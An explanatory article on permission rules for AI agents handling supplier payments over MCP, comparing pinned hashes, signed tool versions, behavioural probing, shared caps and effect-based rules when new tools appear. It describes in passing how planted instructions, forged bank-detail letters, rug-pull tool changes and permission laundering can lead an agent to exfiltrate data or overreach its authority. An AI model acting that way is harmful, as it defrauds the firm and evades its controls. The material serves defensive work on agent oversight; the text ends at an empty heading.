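# Controlling AI agents in financial workflows when new tools appear after the rules are written

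## How an agent gets its tools and what a permission rule covers

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by running a language model in a loop. The model receives the task, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again. A language model alone produces only text, so the agent has to call a tool to read an account, match an invoice or send a payment. A tool is a function outside the model that can read, compute or change something. Firms that use agents in finance therefore write permission rules, which specify what actions an agent may take, what it may act on, and under what conditions.

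People write permission rules for the tools that exist at the time. Later, a software supplier adds a tool or changes an existing one, or a colleague connects the agent to another service, and usually nobody reviews the rules. A rule may then have to cover a tool its author didn't know about.

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its accounts payable, the work of paying suppliers' bills. The agent has three tools. The read_invoice tool gets the contents of a supplier's invoice, match_purchase_order compares the invoice with the company's order, and send_payment instructs the bank to transfer money.

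### From the tool list to the payment

Agents can get their tools in several ways, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is common enough to serve as the reference case. MCP is an open standard that lets an agent's software request a list of tools from a server and then call them. Its current revision dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it about a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the developer kits above 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Automatic reinstallations inflate this count, so it suggests wide use but doesn't measure how many firms run the protocol.

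The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the software into a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent and connects it to the model. A server offers tools, and may be a program on the same machine or a remote service. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server. In the accounts-payable example, one server offers all three tools and has access to the company's accounting system and its bank.

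The host, through its client, sends the server a tools/list request, and the server returns its catalogue of tools. According to the Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name that identifies the tool, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool takes. An entry may also include a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations in which the server's developer describes how the tool behaves. The listed fields do not include a version number.

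The host passes the tools' names, descriptions and schemas to the model along with the user's request. The model doesn't receive the code behind a tool, so it chooses using only this information. Suppose the user asks the agent to settle a supplier's invoice for £3,200. The model proposes read_invoice, then match_purchase_order, and the results show that the order and the invoice agree. The model then produces structured text that names send_payment and fills in the payee, the amount and a reference. No money moves until the host turns this text into a tools/call request, the server runs the function, and the bank makes the transfer. The server returns the result to the host, which adds it to the model's context, and the loop continues.

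An enforcement point is where software checks a model's proposed action against the rules and can stop it before the server executes it. It can sit in the host, in the server, or in a separate program that the messages pass through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the moment a tool is invoked as its unit of analysis, because that is when a model's plan becomes an act in the outside world. Under MCP, the host enforces security policies and handles the user's authorization decisions, while servers must validate their inputs and implement their own access controls.

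### How the list changes

A server's operator can change its list of tools at any time. The Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* guide for Python developers says that a server's catalogue "is not fixed". Contributors to the thread *MCP* on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor, describe ordinary reasons for this. Some servers start with one tool that describes the rest and register the full set only on request. Others offer a login tool and add the user's own tools after the login. Developers do this partly because every tool description adds to the text that the model has to process.

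The specification provides a notice for such changes, and a server declares in advance that it can send one. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client then has to open a long-lived stream and request notices of changes to the tool list by setting a field named toolsListChanged. The server must not send types of notice that the client has not requested. When the list changes, the server "should" send the notice, which in specifications of this kind is a strong recommendation but not an obligation. The notice indicates only that the list has changed, so the host has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one to find out what is new.

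A host can miss a change to a server's tools for some time. Each tool list comes with a time-to-live, the period for which the client may treat it as fresh. In the examples in the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), this is five minutes. The time-to-live is only a hint, so the server may change its tools before it expires, and a client that can't reach the server may keep using the stale list. Missed change notices are not resent either. According to the Python reference pages for the Model Context Protocol, a client whose stream has dropped must subscribe again and fetch the list again.

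The July 2026 revision made the tool lists somewhat more predictable. A server may no longer show different lists to different connections, or change the list as a side effect of another request on the same connection, according to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The second restriction appears to rule out the simplest design in which calling one tool unlocks the rest. The list may still vary over time and with a request's authorization, so a user with wider rights can get a longer list.

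What happens after a notice depends largely on the host. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, by Sørnes and Zubiaga, changed the code editor Zed so that it reloads the tools automatically, without a restart. Users in the Cursor thread complained that their editor did not act on the same notice mid-session. In a host like Zed, a new tool can reach the model during a task, while a host that ignores the notice keeps working from a list that may no longer match the server's tools. Both programs are for programmers, and neither example shows how a bank's software behaves.

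The specification makes recommendations to the host about human oversight but sets few requirements. A person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and the application should show clearly which tools the model has and ask users to confirm operations. The overview in the previous revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) stated more firmly that users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations, but it left implementation to developers. The specification does require clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. MCP cannot determine which servers are trustworthy, so each firm has to decide.

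### Being able to call a tool and being allowed to

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether that party may do what it has requested. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid token, the digital credential that accompanies its requests, and still lack the authority for a particular action. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server returns HTTP error code 401 when the token is missing or invalid, and 403 when the token is valid but lacks the permissions the request needs.

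Authorization in MCP is optional. Where developers use it, it works with scopes, which are broad labels such as "files:read" attached to a token. A payments scope could give the accounts-payable agent access to the payment tools, but somebody must write a finer rule, and make a server or host apply it, to limit the agent to certain payees and amounts. An agent can also gain scopes during a task. When a server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, a client that acts for a user should request a new token that adds the missing scope to the ones it already has.

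*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the tool list from permissions: "Tool availability shows what can be invoked, while authorization governs what is allowed". A server may omit tools that the caller's scopes do not cover, which brings the list closer to what is authorized, but only as precisely as the scopes are defined. Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant that may read a document is not therefore allowed to send it to an outside service for processing.

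The server often uses its own credentials. The Agentic AI Foundation warns developers that a tool server acts on behalf of many callers. This creates what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority can end up using it for someone who has none. If the payment server holds the company's bank credential, the bank cannot tell from that credential which agent or employee requested a transfer, so the server has to check the caller on every request.

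### The company's three rules

The company gives its agent the following rules.

- Rule 1: the agent may use send_payment for up to £5,000, to approved payees only.
- Rule 2: whoever changes a payee's bank details may not pay that payee.
- Rule 3: send_payment may transfer no more than £20,000 a day.

Rule 1 applies least privilege, the principle that an actor should have only the permissions its task requires. An agent that pays routine bills does not need to send £400,000, so the company does not give it permission to. In an Observer article, a writer from the digital-asset bank Sygnum describes the same approach as reading broadly and acting narrowly. The writer's example is the broker Robinhood, where a customer's agent can view the whole portfolio but can trade only with money set aside for it. The article is an opinion piece and includes no test of how well such limits hold.

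Permission rules commonly take one of two forms. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles. For example, everyone with the role of accounts-payable clerk, human or agent, may call send_payment. Attribute-based access control bases each decision on properties of the actor, the action, the resource and the circumstances. Rule 1 is attribute-based because its outcome depends on the amount and on whether the payee's status is "approved". A policy can also combine the two, using a role to grant access to a tool and attributes to limit each use of it.

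Rule 3 depends on the payments already made that day. Four payments of £5,000 use up the daily allowance, so a fifth breaks Rule 3 even though it satisfies Rule 1. An enforcement point that checks each call in isolation cannot apply the cap because it has no running total.

Rule 2 also needs a record of past actions. It is based on separation of duties, a much older financial control under which no single actor may carry out two steps that together allow fraud or serious error. A clerk who can replace a supplier's account number with his own and then pay the supplier's next genuine invoice can steal money while every document looks correct. If the steps are divided between two people, he needs an accomplice. With an agent, the danger also includes mistakes and deception by outsiders. For example, a forged letter announcing new bank details could lead the agent to change the record and then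 pay the forger. Both are cases of overreach, in which an agent acts beyond what its user or firm authorized.

Permission rules work only if every payment is checked. The general principle, called complete mediation, is that every access must go through a check. Zhou and Zhang observe that this is harder with agents, because a single action may set off effects across several tools, other agents and outside services. When no rule covers an action, a default-deny system blocks it, while a default-allow system lets it through.

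### Four ways in which capability grows

The simplest way for an agent to get a new tool is for one to be added to a server the company already uses. The company has approved the server and the agent's token is valid there, so the new tool appears in the response to the next tools/list request. This is normal because the number of public tools is growing quickly.

A firm may also connect a new server, which adds a whole catalogue of tools at once. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't require a central register of tool names. It recommends that names be unique within a server, but two servers may each offer a tool named "search" or "send_payment". The specification advises hosts to add a prefix to tell such tools apart, and warns that the names servers give themselves may also be the same. New combinations of tools matter as much as new names. A post on tool annotations by MCP's maintainers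 (2026) argues that because users routinely combine tools from several servers, risk is a property of the whole session rather than of any single server. For example, an email server that is fairly harmless by itself gives an agent that also has read_invoice a way to send suppliers' bank details out of the company.

Tool drift is a change in what an approved tool does or returns, whether or not its name, description or version also changes. For example, send_payment might at first reject any payee missing from the company's approved list, but a later release might add unknown payees to that list automatically. If the developer also rewrites the tool's description, a host can detect the difference by comparing the new tool list with the old one. If only the code behind the tool changes, the tool lists are identical and the server has no list change to announce.

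Some tools have hardly any fixed function. A browser can operate any website the agent can reach, and a code runner can do whatever its environment permits. The specification includes an example named execute_sql, which takes a region and a database query as text. The query may read one row or, if the database account has the rights, delete a table, but the tool's name is the same in both cases. What such a tool can do may also grow without any change to the tool. For example, if somebody adds a payment page to an internal website, an agent with a browser has a new way to pay. According to the maintainers' post, the code runner is central to attacks that steal data, because a single planted instruction could make an agent with unrestricted access to one send data out.

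Some months after the company wrote its rules, three new tools appear on its server. The schedule_payment tool lets the agent register a payment for the bank to make on a later date. The update_payee_account tool lets it replace the bank details on a payee's record. The run_batch_file tool lets it submit a file of instructions, which the accounting system carries out one after another. Once the host fetches the new list, the model can propose calls to all three.

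Rules 1 and 3 mention send_payment but none of the new tools. Rule 2 forbids a combination of acts, but the agent had no tool for one of them when the company wrote the rule. If the enforcement point allows any action that no rule forbids, the agent can schedule a payment of any size. Under default deny, the agent can't use any of the three new tools until somebody writes rules for them, and each later tool will bring the same delay. The company wants its payment limit, separation of duties and daily cap to apply to new tools as soon as they arrive, even though no one has told the rules' author about them.

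## Measurements of live tools: how many arrive and how often they change

The company's trouble with schedule_payment, update_payee_account and run_batch_file would matter little if servers rarely added tools or changed approved ones. Several 2026 studies measured one or the other on public MCP servers.

### How many tools arrive

The largest count is in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that mention an MCP server and added the catalogue of Smithery, a registry of these servers. This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, unrelated code, projects that no user had starred and entries without clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers with a total of 177,436 tools.

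By this count, the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. But the count dates each tool by when its server was created, and Stein read each server's documentation only once, so a tool that a developer added to an existing server doesn't appear as a new arrival. The figures show that a firm can connect its agents to far more servers than a year earlier, but not how often developers add tools to a server the firm already uses.

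A language model then sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. For example, read_invoice would be a perception tool and send_payment an action tool. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled a sample of 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's in 81% of cases.

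Action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured usage by downloads of server packages from NPM and PyPI, the main stores for JavaScript and Python code, and found download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. Each download counts as one use of every tool in the package, whether or not an agent ever calls that tool, so the 65% is not a share of calls. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools. The rise in their usage came mainly from developers installing programs that operate a browser or a whole computer. These general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and it is hard to tell from their names what they are used for.

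Stein also looked for signs that developers had used AI to build servers. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A single trace in a project's first month was enough, such as a coding agent credited as co-author or a settings file for one, so the 62% includes servers that people largely wrote themselves. The method also misses many cases. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector classed the documentation of 85 as AI-written, but Stein's method had found traces in only 24 of those. Either way, making a tool now takes less labour than it did, and a shortage of programmers is unlikely to slow the supply.

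### Tools that can pay

Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of the tools and about 5% of server downloads. Stein examined payments more closely, as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. A language model rated each server's payment functions from 0 to 4. A server got 0 if it had none, 1 if it only showed payment information, and 2 if it created a payment request or link. It got 3 if it paid through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and 4 if it paid directly, for example by moving cryptocurrency from a wallet. Six human raters agreed with the model on 83% of servers.

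The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein's text describes these as servers that can execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with any payment tools, so the total may include some that only prepare a request. Stein saw a trend towards direct payment in cryptocurrency, where regulators have less oversight and a mistaken transfer is harder to reverse.

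The count also leaves out general-purpose tools that an agent could use to make payments. One of the worked examples that Stein gave the model is a program that runs commands and controls the mouse and keyboard. It scores 0 because it is not focused on payments, but an agent could use it to pay a bill on a bank's website, and a supervisor who watched only the payment servers would miss that agent.

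The monitor is part of an ongoing collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Its main advantage is speed. An agent wallet for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Stein estimates that surveys of regulated companies detect such a development months or a year later. Stein proposes that the authorities use the monitor as an early scan to decide which firms to interview and what usage data to request. For financial stability, Stein suggests also measuring agents' share of all transactions and how closely their actions move together, neither of which can be found in a public code repository.

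Public data are weakest on the tools that banks use internally. The download figures omit copies from private mirrors, cached installations, remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in commercial chatbots. A bank that writes its own server for its payment system need not publish anything. Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and warns that downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Information about what banks have put into service has to come from their own case reports.

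### How often published servers change

Finding out whether a server changes after approval requires observing it more than once. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents cope with changing servers, compares successive versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the initial versions and withdrawn another 22.1%. The changes between versions included new tools and rewritten descriptions. Unlike a firm that connects to a remote server, a firm that runs an old release on its own machine gets these changes only when it upgrades.

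In the same study, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks, mostly because of faulty deployments. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security scan of servers on the open internet in July 2026, reports that the number of confirmed servers fell by 41.6% between two runs within 72 hours. The paper attributes this to servers coming and going, but a scan can also miss a server that happens not to respond, so the figure is poor evidence of how long servers last.

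The most careful of the repeated measurements found relatively little change in existing records. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reconstructed 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry over 89 days, during which it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Among the servers present at the start, 11.9% had a change in some field of their record within 30 days, and 3.3% had a change in their description.

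These shares are much lower than one would expect from the daily rate of change. On a typical day, about 1.47% of records changed. If changes were spread randomly across servers, about 36% of servers would have changed after 30 days (1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰), three times the share Bharti observed. The observed share is lower because the same servers change repeatedly. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes, and three-quarters never changed.

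Re-checking only the servers that have changed often in the past works badly. Re-checking the 5% with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose description changed next. Few servers had any history of description changes to rank them by, and about half of the changes occurred on servers that had only just joined the registry. Bharti recommends a new check whenever the text changes, plus a periodic check of the whole catalogue.

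The registry description summarizes a whole server in at most 100 characters. A host receives tool descriptions separately, through tools/list, so a server could add run_batch_file without changing its registry description. Bharti's percentages therefore don't estimate how often the company's tool list will change.

### Calling the same tools for eleven weeks

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to the same tools for eleven weeks to observe what the tools do when called, which registry records and tool lists do not show. They chose public servers that came from reputable publishers and needed no access key, fixed the exact version of each, and called only tools that read data. Sixteen servers with 59 tools produced usable records. The tools covered files, databases, web search, documentation, weather and similar subjects, and none made payments.

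The researchers first sent every request three times to measure how much each tool's answers varied when the request stayed the same. Before comparing answers, they removed details that always change, such as timestamps and request numbers. They then repeated the requests eleven times, first after one day and last after 77 days, and scored how much the answers differed from the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. A tool counted as drifted if this difference exceeded the variation among its first answers, so any difference counted for a tool whose first answers had been identical.

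Seven of the 59 tools (about 12%) drifted. Three more appeared to drift, but Chen and colleagues traced those cases to their own measuring equipment and excluded them. All 16 servers reported the same version number throughout.

Three of the seven tools belonged to a weather server and returned new weather data. This counts as drift under the study's definition, but the tools are meant to do it, just as read_invoice should return a different result when a supplier sends a new invoice. Another three, two for files and one on a reference server, changed after the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same versions. The servers depend on a code library that checks inputs, and their developers had allowed a range of library versions rather than fixing one. The error messages changed form, and the researchers infer that this happened because the reinstallation fetched a different version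 within that range.

The seventh tool recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers differed from the originals by 0.10 after a day and 0.54 after 22 days, and by day 55 they did not resemble the originals at all. The answers from two other tools on the same server did not change. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the online service behind the tool but do not identify a cause.

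A version number identifies one release of the server's own code. It doesn't cover the libraries installed with that code or any remote service the code calls. The company could keep its payment server on the same version and still find that it behaves differently after a routine reinstallation, or after the bank changes its own systems.

None of the seven changes showed signs of malice, and only the recommender's would puzzle a user. The sample is small and made up of hand-picked, read-only tools, so the 12% figure is not an estimate for a bank's payment tools. The seven cases do show that a tool's behaviour can change while its version stays fixed.

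### Pinning and signing a definition

The safeguard that takes the least work is to pin the approved definition of each tool. A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint. When the company approves send_payment, its host hashes the tool's name, description and input schema and stores the result. The host computes the hash again each time it fetches the tool list. If the two hashes differ, it withholds the tool until someone has looked at the new definition. It can also withhold any tool without a stored hash, because that tool is new.

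Harmless edits trigger the same alert as dangerous ones, and small technical errors can cause false alerts. In one of Bharti's checks, 34 of 781 stored judgements looked out of date only because one program removed blank spaces before hashing and the other did not.

A pinned hash also doesn't cover the tool's code. Chen and colleagues mixed a genuine tool with four altered ones that had the same definition. Selecting by hash found the genuine tool 20% of the time, no better than chance. If a new release of send_payment starts adding unknown payees to the approved list, but its developer leaves the description unchanged, the hash still matches.

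A hash doesn't establish who wrote a definition either. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes extending MCP with digital signatures, version numbers and renewed consent. The tool's provider publishes a public key and uses the matching secret key to sign each version's complete definition, including the permissions the tool needs. The host verifies the signature with the public key, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores the version number with a hash of the definition. If the version number later increases, the host asks for approval again. If the number is the same but the hash differs, the host reports tampering and requires fresh approval. The firm decides in advance whether the host should allow, warn about or block versions older than the approved one.

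The design addresses two threats. In the first, a stranger's tool imitates a trusted one, and the signature exposes it unless the stranger has obtained the provider's secret key. In the second, which security researchers call a rug pull, a provider or intruder changes a tool for the worse after users have approved it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper program whose operator changes the code on the server but keeps the same name and version. But their checks cover only the tool's definition, so an operator who changes the code and leaves the signed definition untouched passes all of them.

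To narrow this gap, a tool's definition may include a hash of the formal contract for the service behind the tool. The contract lists the requests the service accepts and the form of its answers. Adding a field for a payment date would change the hash. If the service stopped checking payees against the approved list, the hash probably would not change, because the same requests and answers would still be valid.

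Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype to show that the design is feasible, but they report no measurements of how many harmful changes it stops. They acknowledge that providers and hosts would all have to adopt it, that somebody must manage the keys, and that requests for renewed approval need careful design if users are to read them. There could be many such requests. If a firm's tools changed as those in *MCPEvol-Bench* did, it would have to renew approval for about a third of them by the latest version.

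### Testing what a tool does

Probing checks the tool's behaviour itself. In the gate that Chen and colleagues designed, the firm sends a tool up to 512 valid test requests at the time of approval and stores the answers. Before a later use, the gate repeats m of these requests and scores each new answer from 0, identical to the stored one, to 1, entirely different. It lets the tool through if the average score is at most

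s + ε, where ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

Here s is the average difference between two runs of the unchanged tool, and ε is a margin for sampling error. With the tolerated probability of error δ at 5% and all 512 requests in use, ε is 0.06. The gate is mathematically guaranteed to refuse, with at least 95% probability, any altered tool whose true average difference exceeds s by more than 2ε, or 0.12 here.

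The researchers tested the gate with an agent on 16 tasks that involved calculators and unit converters. In half the conditions, they replaced the servers with altered ones that kept the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. To find the wrong values, they repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers. They could not check some calls, such as those that returned images, so the number of checked calls differs between conditions.

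| Servers | Gate | Checked calls that returned a wrong value | Tasks that received a wrong value | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Off | 0 of 1,388 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Genuine | On | 0 of 1,347 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered | Off | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered | On | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 102 |

The gate reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9, and two repetitions of the experiment gave the same task counts. It refused 102 calls, yet the benchmark scored all 16 tasks as successful in every condition. That score is weak evidence that the agent completed the tasks correctly, because the benchmark also passed the 15 tasks in which the agent had worked with wrong values and one task in which the gate had refused every call to the protected servers. A finance department would notice a refused call to send_payment because the supplier would remain unpaid.

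The gate's measurable overhead was the roughly 126,000 test calls it made with the altered servers, to supervise an agent that made 1,323 calls. A simpler rule, which scored each answer only as identical or different, needed about 8,400 test calls and left eight tasks affected. This test suited the simpler rule because the tools' answers never varied on their own. In other tests, the rule performed much worse with tools whose answers vary for harmless reasons.

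All 20 wrong values that got past the full gate came from two tools. One does calculations on a stored table of numbers. Its test requests named tables that nobody had created, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The other converts units in batches. The automatic generator produced only seven different requests for it, and none of them used the altered part. Repeating the same requests could not have caught the wrong values from either tool.

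The gate can also miss rare misbehaviour, for a related reason. Suppose an altered send_payment works correctly except with one supplier in a thousand. The probability that 512 random requests all miss that supplier is 0.999⁵¹², or about 60%. Even if one request involves that supplier, the wrong answer raises the average by at most 0.002, far below the margin of 0.06. In a further study, Chen and colleagues altered the answers to about one request in twenty, and the gate accepted the altered version of 14 of 22 locally run tools. A stricter rule, which they added after seeing the results, caught every altered version whose answers to the full set of test requests differed by more than the tool's normal variation, but it also refused every legitimate update that changed an answer.

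On the real servers from the eleven-week study, the simple rule with at most 32 requests per tool refused three of the seven drifted tools. Three of the other four had only one recorded request each, too few for the gate to refuse anything.

Payment tools are harder to test because a test request to send_payment moves money. Chen and colleagues say that probing must be limited to read-only tools or an isolated copy of the system. In such a copy, the company could request a payment to an unlisted supplier, and a tool that had stopped checking payees would accept it. The result applies to the live tool only if it runs the same code and settings as the copy. Probing can also miss changes that don't affect a tool's responses. For example, a tool could start sending invoice data to an outsider and still return exactly what it returned before. Follow-up requests can reveal a side effect inside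 the test system, such as a changed balance, but not a message sent outside it.

The methods therefore fail on different changes.

| Change | Pinned hash | Signed versions (ETDI) | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool on an approved server | Flags it as unknown | Asks for consent | Has no stored answers to compare |
| A new description or argument | Detects it | Asks for consent to the new version | Misses it unless answers change |
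| New code that gives different answers under the same definition | Misses it | Misses it unless the service contract changes | Detects it if the test requests reach the difference |
| New code that gives the same answers but has another side effect | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless a later request can read the effect |
| A new payment page within reach of an unchanged browser tool | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless a test request visits the page |

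A firm can combine these methods, with hashes on every fetch of the tool list and probes for the few tools whose failure would be costly. But each method compares a tool with a state that somebody has already approved, and nobody has approved any state of schedule_payment. A host can hold the tool back on the day it arrives, and a signature can confirm which supplier published it. Whether the £5,000 limit and the daily cap apply depends on what the tool does with money. The company must either work that out itself or rely on a label that describes the tool's effects.

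## Formal arguments: which rules can cover a tool that did not exist

The company can tie its payment limit to the name of the tool the agent calls, to the effect of the call, or to the resource the call ultimately acts on, such as a bank account or the supplier ledger. Rule 1 is currently tied to a name, because it limits send_payment. If it were tied to an effect, it would let the agent move up to £5,000 at a time to approved payees, whatever tool it used. If it were tied to a resource, it would limit what the company's bank account pays out on the agent's instructions.

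When a new tool appears, a rule that lists tools by name needs a new entry. A rule based on effects needs an effect label for the tool, which records what kind of effect the tool can have. A rule based on a resource needs no information about the tool, as long as every route to the resource passes through the rule's check.

| New tool | Rules tied to names | Rules tied to effects | Rules tied to resources |
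|---|---|---|---|
| schedule_payment | No rule mentions it. Default allow permits a payment of any size, and default deny permits none | With the label "moves money", the limit, the payee check and the daily cap apply when the agent registers the payment | The same limits apply at the bank account on the day the money leaves |
| update_payee_account | No rule mentions it. Under default allow, the agent can change a supplier's details and then pay the new account | With the label "changes payee details", Rule 2 stops the agent from paying that supplier afterwards | The ledger records who changed the details, and the check at the bank account needs that record |
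| run_batch_file | No rule mentions it. Under default allow, the file can contain any instruction | A label can warn that the file may move money, but the amounts and payees are inside the file, so the checker has to read it or refuse it | Each payment in the file reaches the account as a separate transfer, and the check applies to each |

A check on effects can block a payment before anything has happened, while the agent can still correct its request, whereas a check at the account may block a scheduled payment weeks later, on the day the supplier expects the money. The bank also can't see whether an invoice matched an order. Rule 2 involves two resources, so it works at the account only if the bank or a payment gateway receives the ledger's history of changes.

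Effect rules fail when the label is wrong. The arguments below mostly assume that the labels are right, because experiments are needed to find out how well people or models can assign them.

### One cap or two

Suppose the company responds to schedule_payment by copying Rule 3, so that each of the two payment tools may transfer £20,000 a day. The agent can then make four £5,000 payments with each tool, moving £40,000 in a day while obeying both caps. A third copy for run_batch_file would raise the daily total to £60,000. If the company instead keeps one counter for all money the agent moves, the daily total stays capped at £20,000 however many payment tools there are.

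Zhou and Zhang describe the same fault in delegated work. An agent permitted to buy one item passes the job to two purchasing agents, each also permitted to buy one, and together they buy two. Surapani and colleagues also identify limits that span several calls as one of the two main gaps in the authorization systems they reviewed.

A shared counter can still fail if two payments reach it at once. Suppose the daily limit is £20,000, the agent has spent £17,000, and two copies of it each request £3,000. If both checks read the counter before either payment updates it, both pass, and the day's total is £23,000. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the remaining allowance and reserving part of it in a single indivisible step. The first request then reserves the last £3,000, and the second is refused.

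Failed connections cause a related problem. If the bank doesn't respond, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and a second attempt might pay the supplier twice. Ordinary payment software gives both attempts the same identifier so that the bank can recognize the repeat. But after a timeout, an agent may split the £3,000 into two payments or switch to schedule_payment, and the identifier then no longer matches. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the allowance reserved until the bank confirms the outcome, although this can hold up other invoices.

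The company also has to choose which day a scheduled payment counts towards. If it counts on the day the agent registers it, the agent can register £20,000 on each of five days for payment on the same Friday, when £100,000 will leave the account. Counting it on the payment date prevents this.

### What default deny solves and what it costs

Under default deny, a new tool does not expand what the agent may do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a default-deny system that checks an agent's tool calls against a list of rules. Each rule applies to one named tool and sets conditions on its arguments. If no rule matches a call, the system blocks it and returns an error message to the agent.

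The drawback is that the agent can't do some of its work. If the accounting software supplier withdraws send_payment and offers schedule_payment instead, the agent can't pay anyone until someone writes a new rule. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that such withdrawals are common enough to matter.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a dilemma in setting permissions for agents that acquire tools and habits over time. A broad permission, such as the one a firm may be tempted to grant for everything on the server, gives later versions of the agent more authority than their tasks need. A narrow permission that cannot change eventually stops useful work, or produces so many confirmation requests that users tire of them.

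The company can reduce the delay by applying default deny to effects, so that the enforcement point refuses any tool without an effect label. Once schedule_payment has the label "moves money", the existing limits cover it. Somebody still has to examine the tool, but the rules don't need to be rewritten. Default deny does not protect against a permitted tool that changes its behaviour, or against two permitted tools that together do something forbidden.

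### Permitted tools with a forbidden result

Rule 2 forbids such a combination because it bars the agent from paying a supplier whose bank details it has changed. The enforcement point therefore needs a record of past actions. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why with two histories from software deployment. In the safe history, an agent selects new code, records a review and sends users' traffic to the code. In the unsafe one, it skips the review. The last action is identical in both, so a checker without memory must either allow both or block both, and it will be wrong in one case.

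In the accounts-payable example, the last action is a £3,200 payment to an approved supplier. The enforcement point should refuse the payment if the agent changed that supplier's details an hour earlier, and allow it otherwise.

A firm could try to examine every pair of tools in advance. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The company's first three tools form 3 pairs, and its six tools form 15. A firm with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs, and one more tool would add 50 more. Some harmful results occur only when three tools are combined, and 50 tools form 19,600 sets of three.

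Effect labels make the task much smaller. If the 50 tools have five kinds of effect, there are only ten pairs of different kinds to consider, plus combinations within each kind, such as two payment tools that share a cap. A new tool with an existing label adds no new pairs. Some tools have more than one effect and need several labels, but the number of kinds can stay small as the number of tools grows.

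Checking pairs is also insufficient in principle. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) models a system as a set of capabilities with rules for how they combine, such as "A and B together give C". If one agent has only A and another has only B, they can reach C only together. A diagram with arrows from single capabilities to single results can't represent this, because an arrow from A to C would mean that A suffices alone. Spera notes that logicians and security engineers already knew the basic phenomenon, and that the counterexample is deliberately minimal.

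Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from two public test collections and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most of these steps are ordinary, such as booking a flight only after price and visa checks, so the figure measures how common joint requirements are, not how often agents cause harm. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

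Given a complete list of combination rules, a program can quickly work out everything that a set of tools can reach. It starts with the tools the agent has, adds whatever they make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. Writing a complete list is difficult because it will omit any combination that nobody thought of.

Data can also pass through several permitted steps and end up somewhere forbidden. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this permission laundering. For example, an agent reads a confidential document, summarizes it and sends the summary outside the firm, and every tool passes its own check. To prevent this, they attach a list of allowed destinations to each piece of data, and anything made from several pieces may go only to destinations on all of their lists. If an invoice may go to the ledger or the auditor, and a bank statement only to the ledger,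 a summary of both may go only to the ledger. The method depends on accurate tool descriptions and covers only data movements that pass through the checking program.

An agent with access to a dangerous combination of tools won't necessarily use it. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looked for such combinations among skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. One skill could read files and another could send data over the network, and scanning each skill alone found nothing wrong. In a control test, models complied with the forbidden request most often when they had no skills installed, in 17 of 18 cases. Whether the harm occurred depended more on the model than on the pair of skills. A permission rule still has to cover dangerous combinations, because the firm may change the model later.

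### What no program can decide

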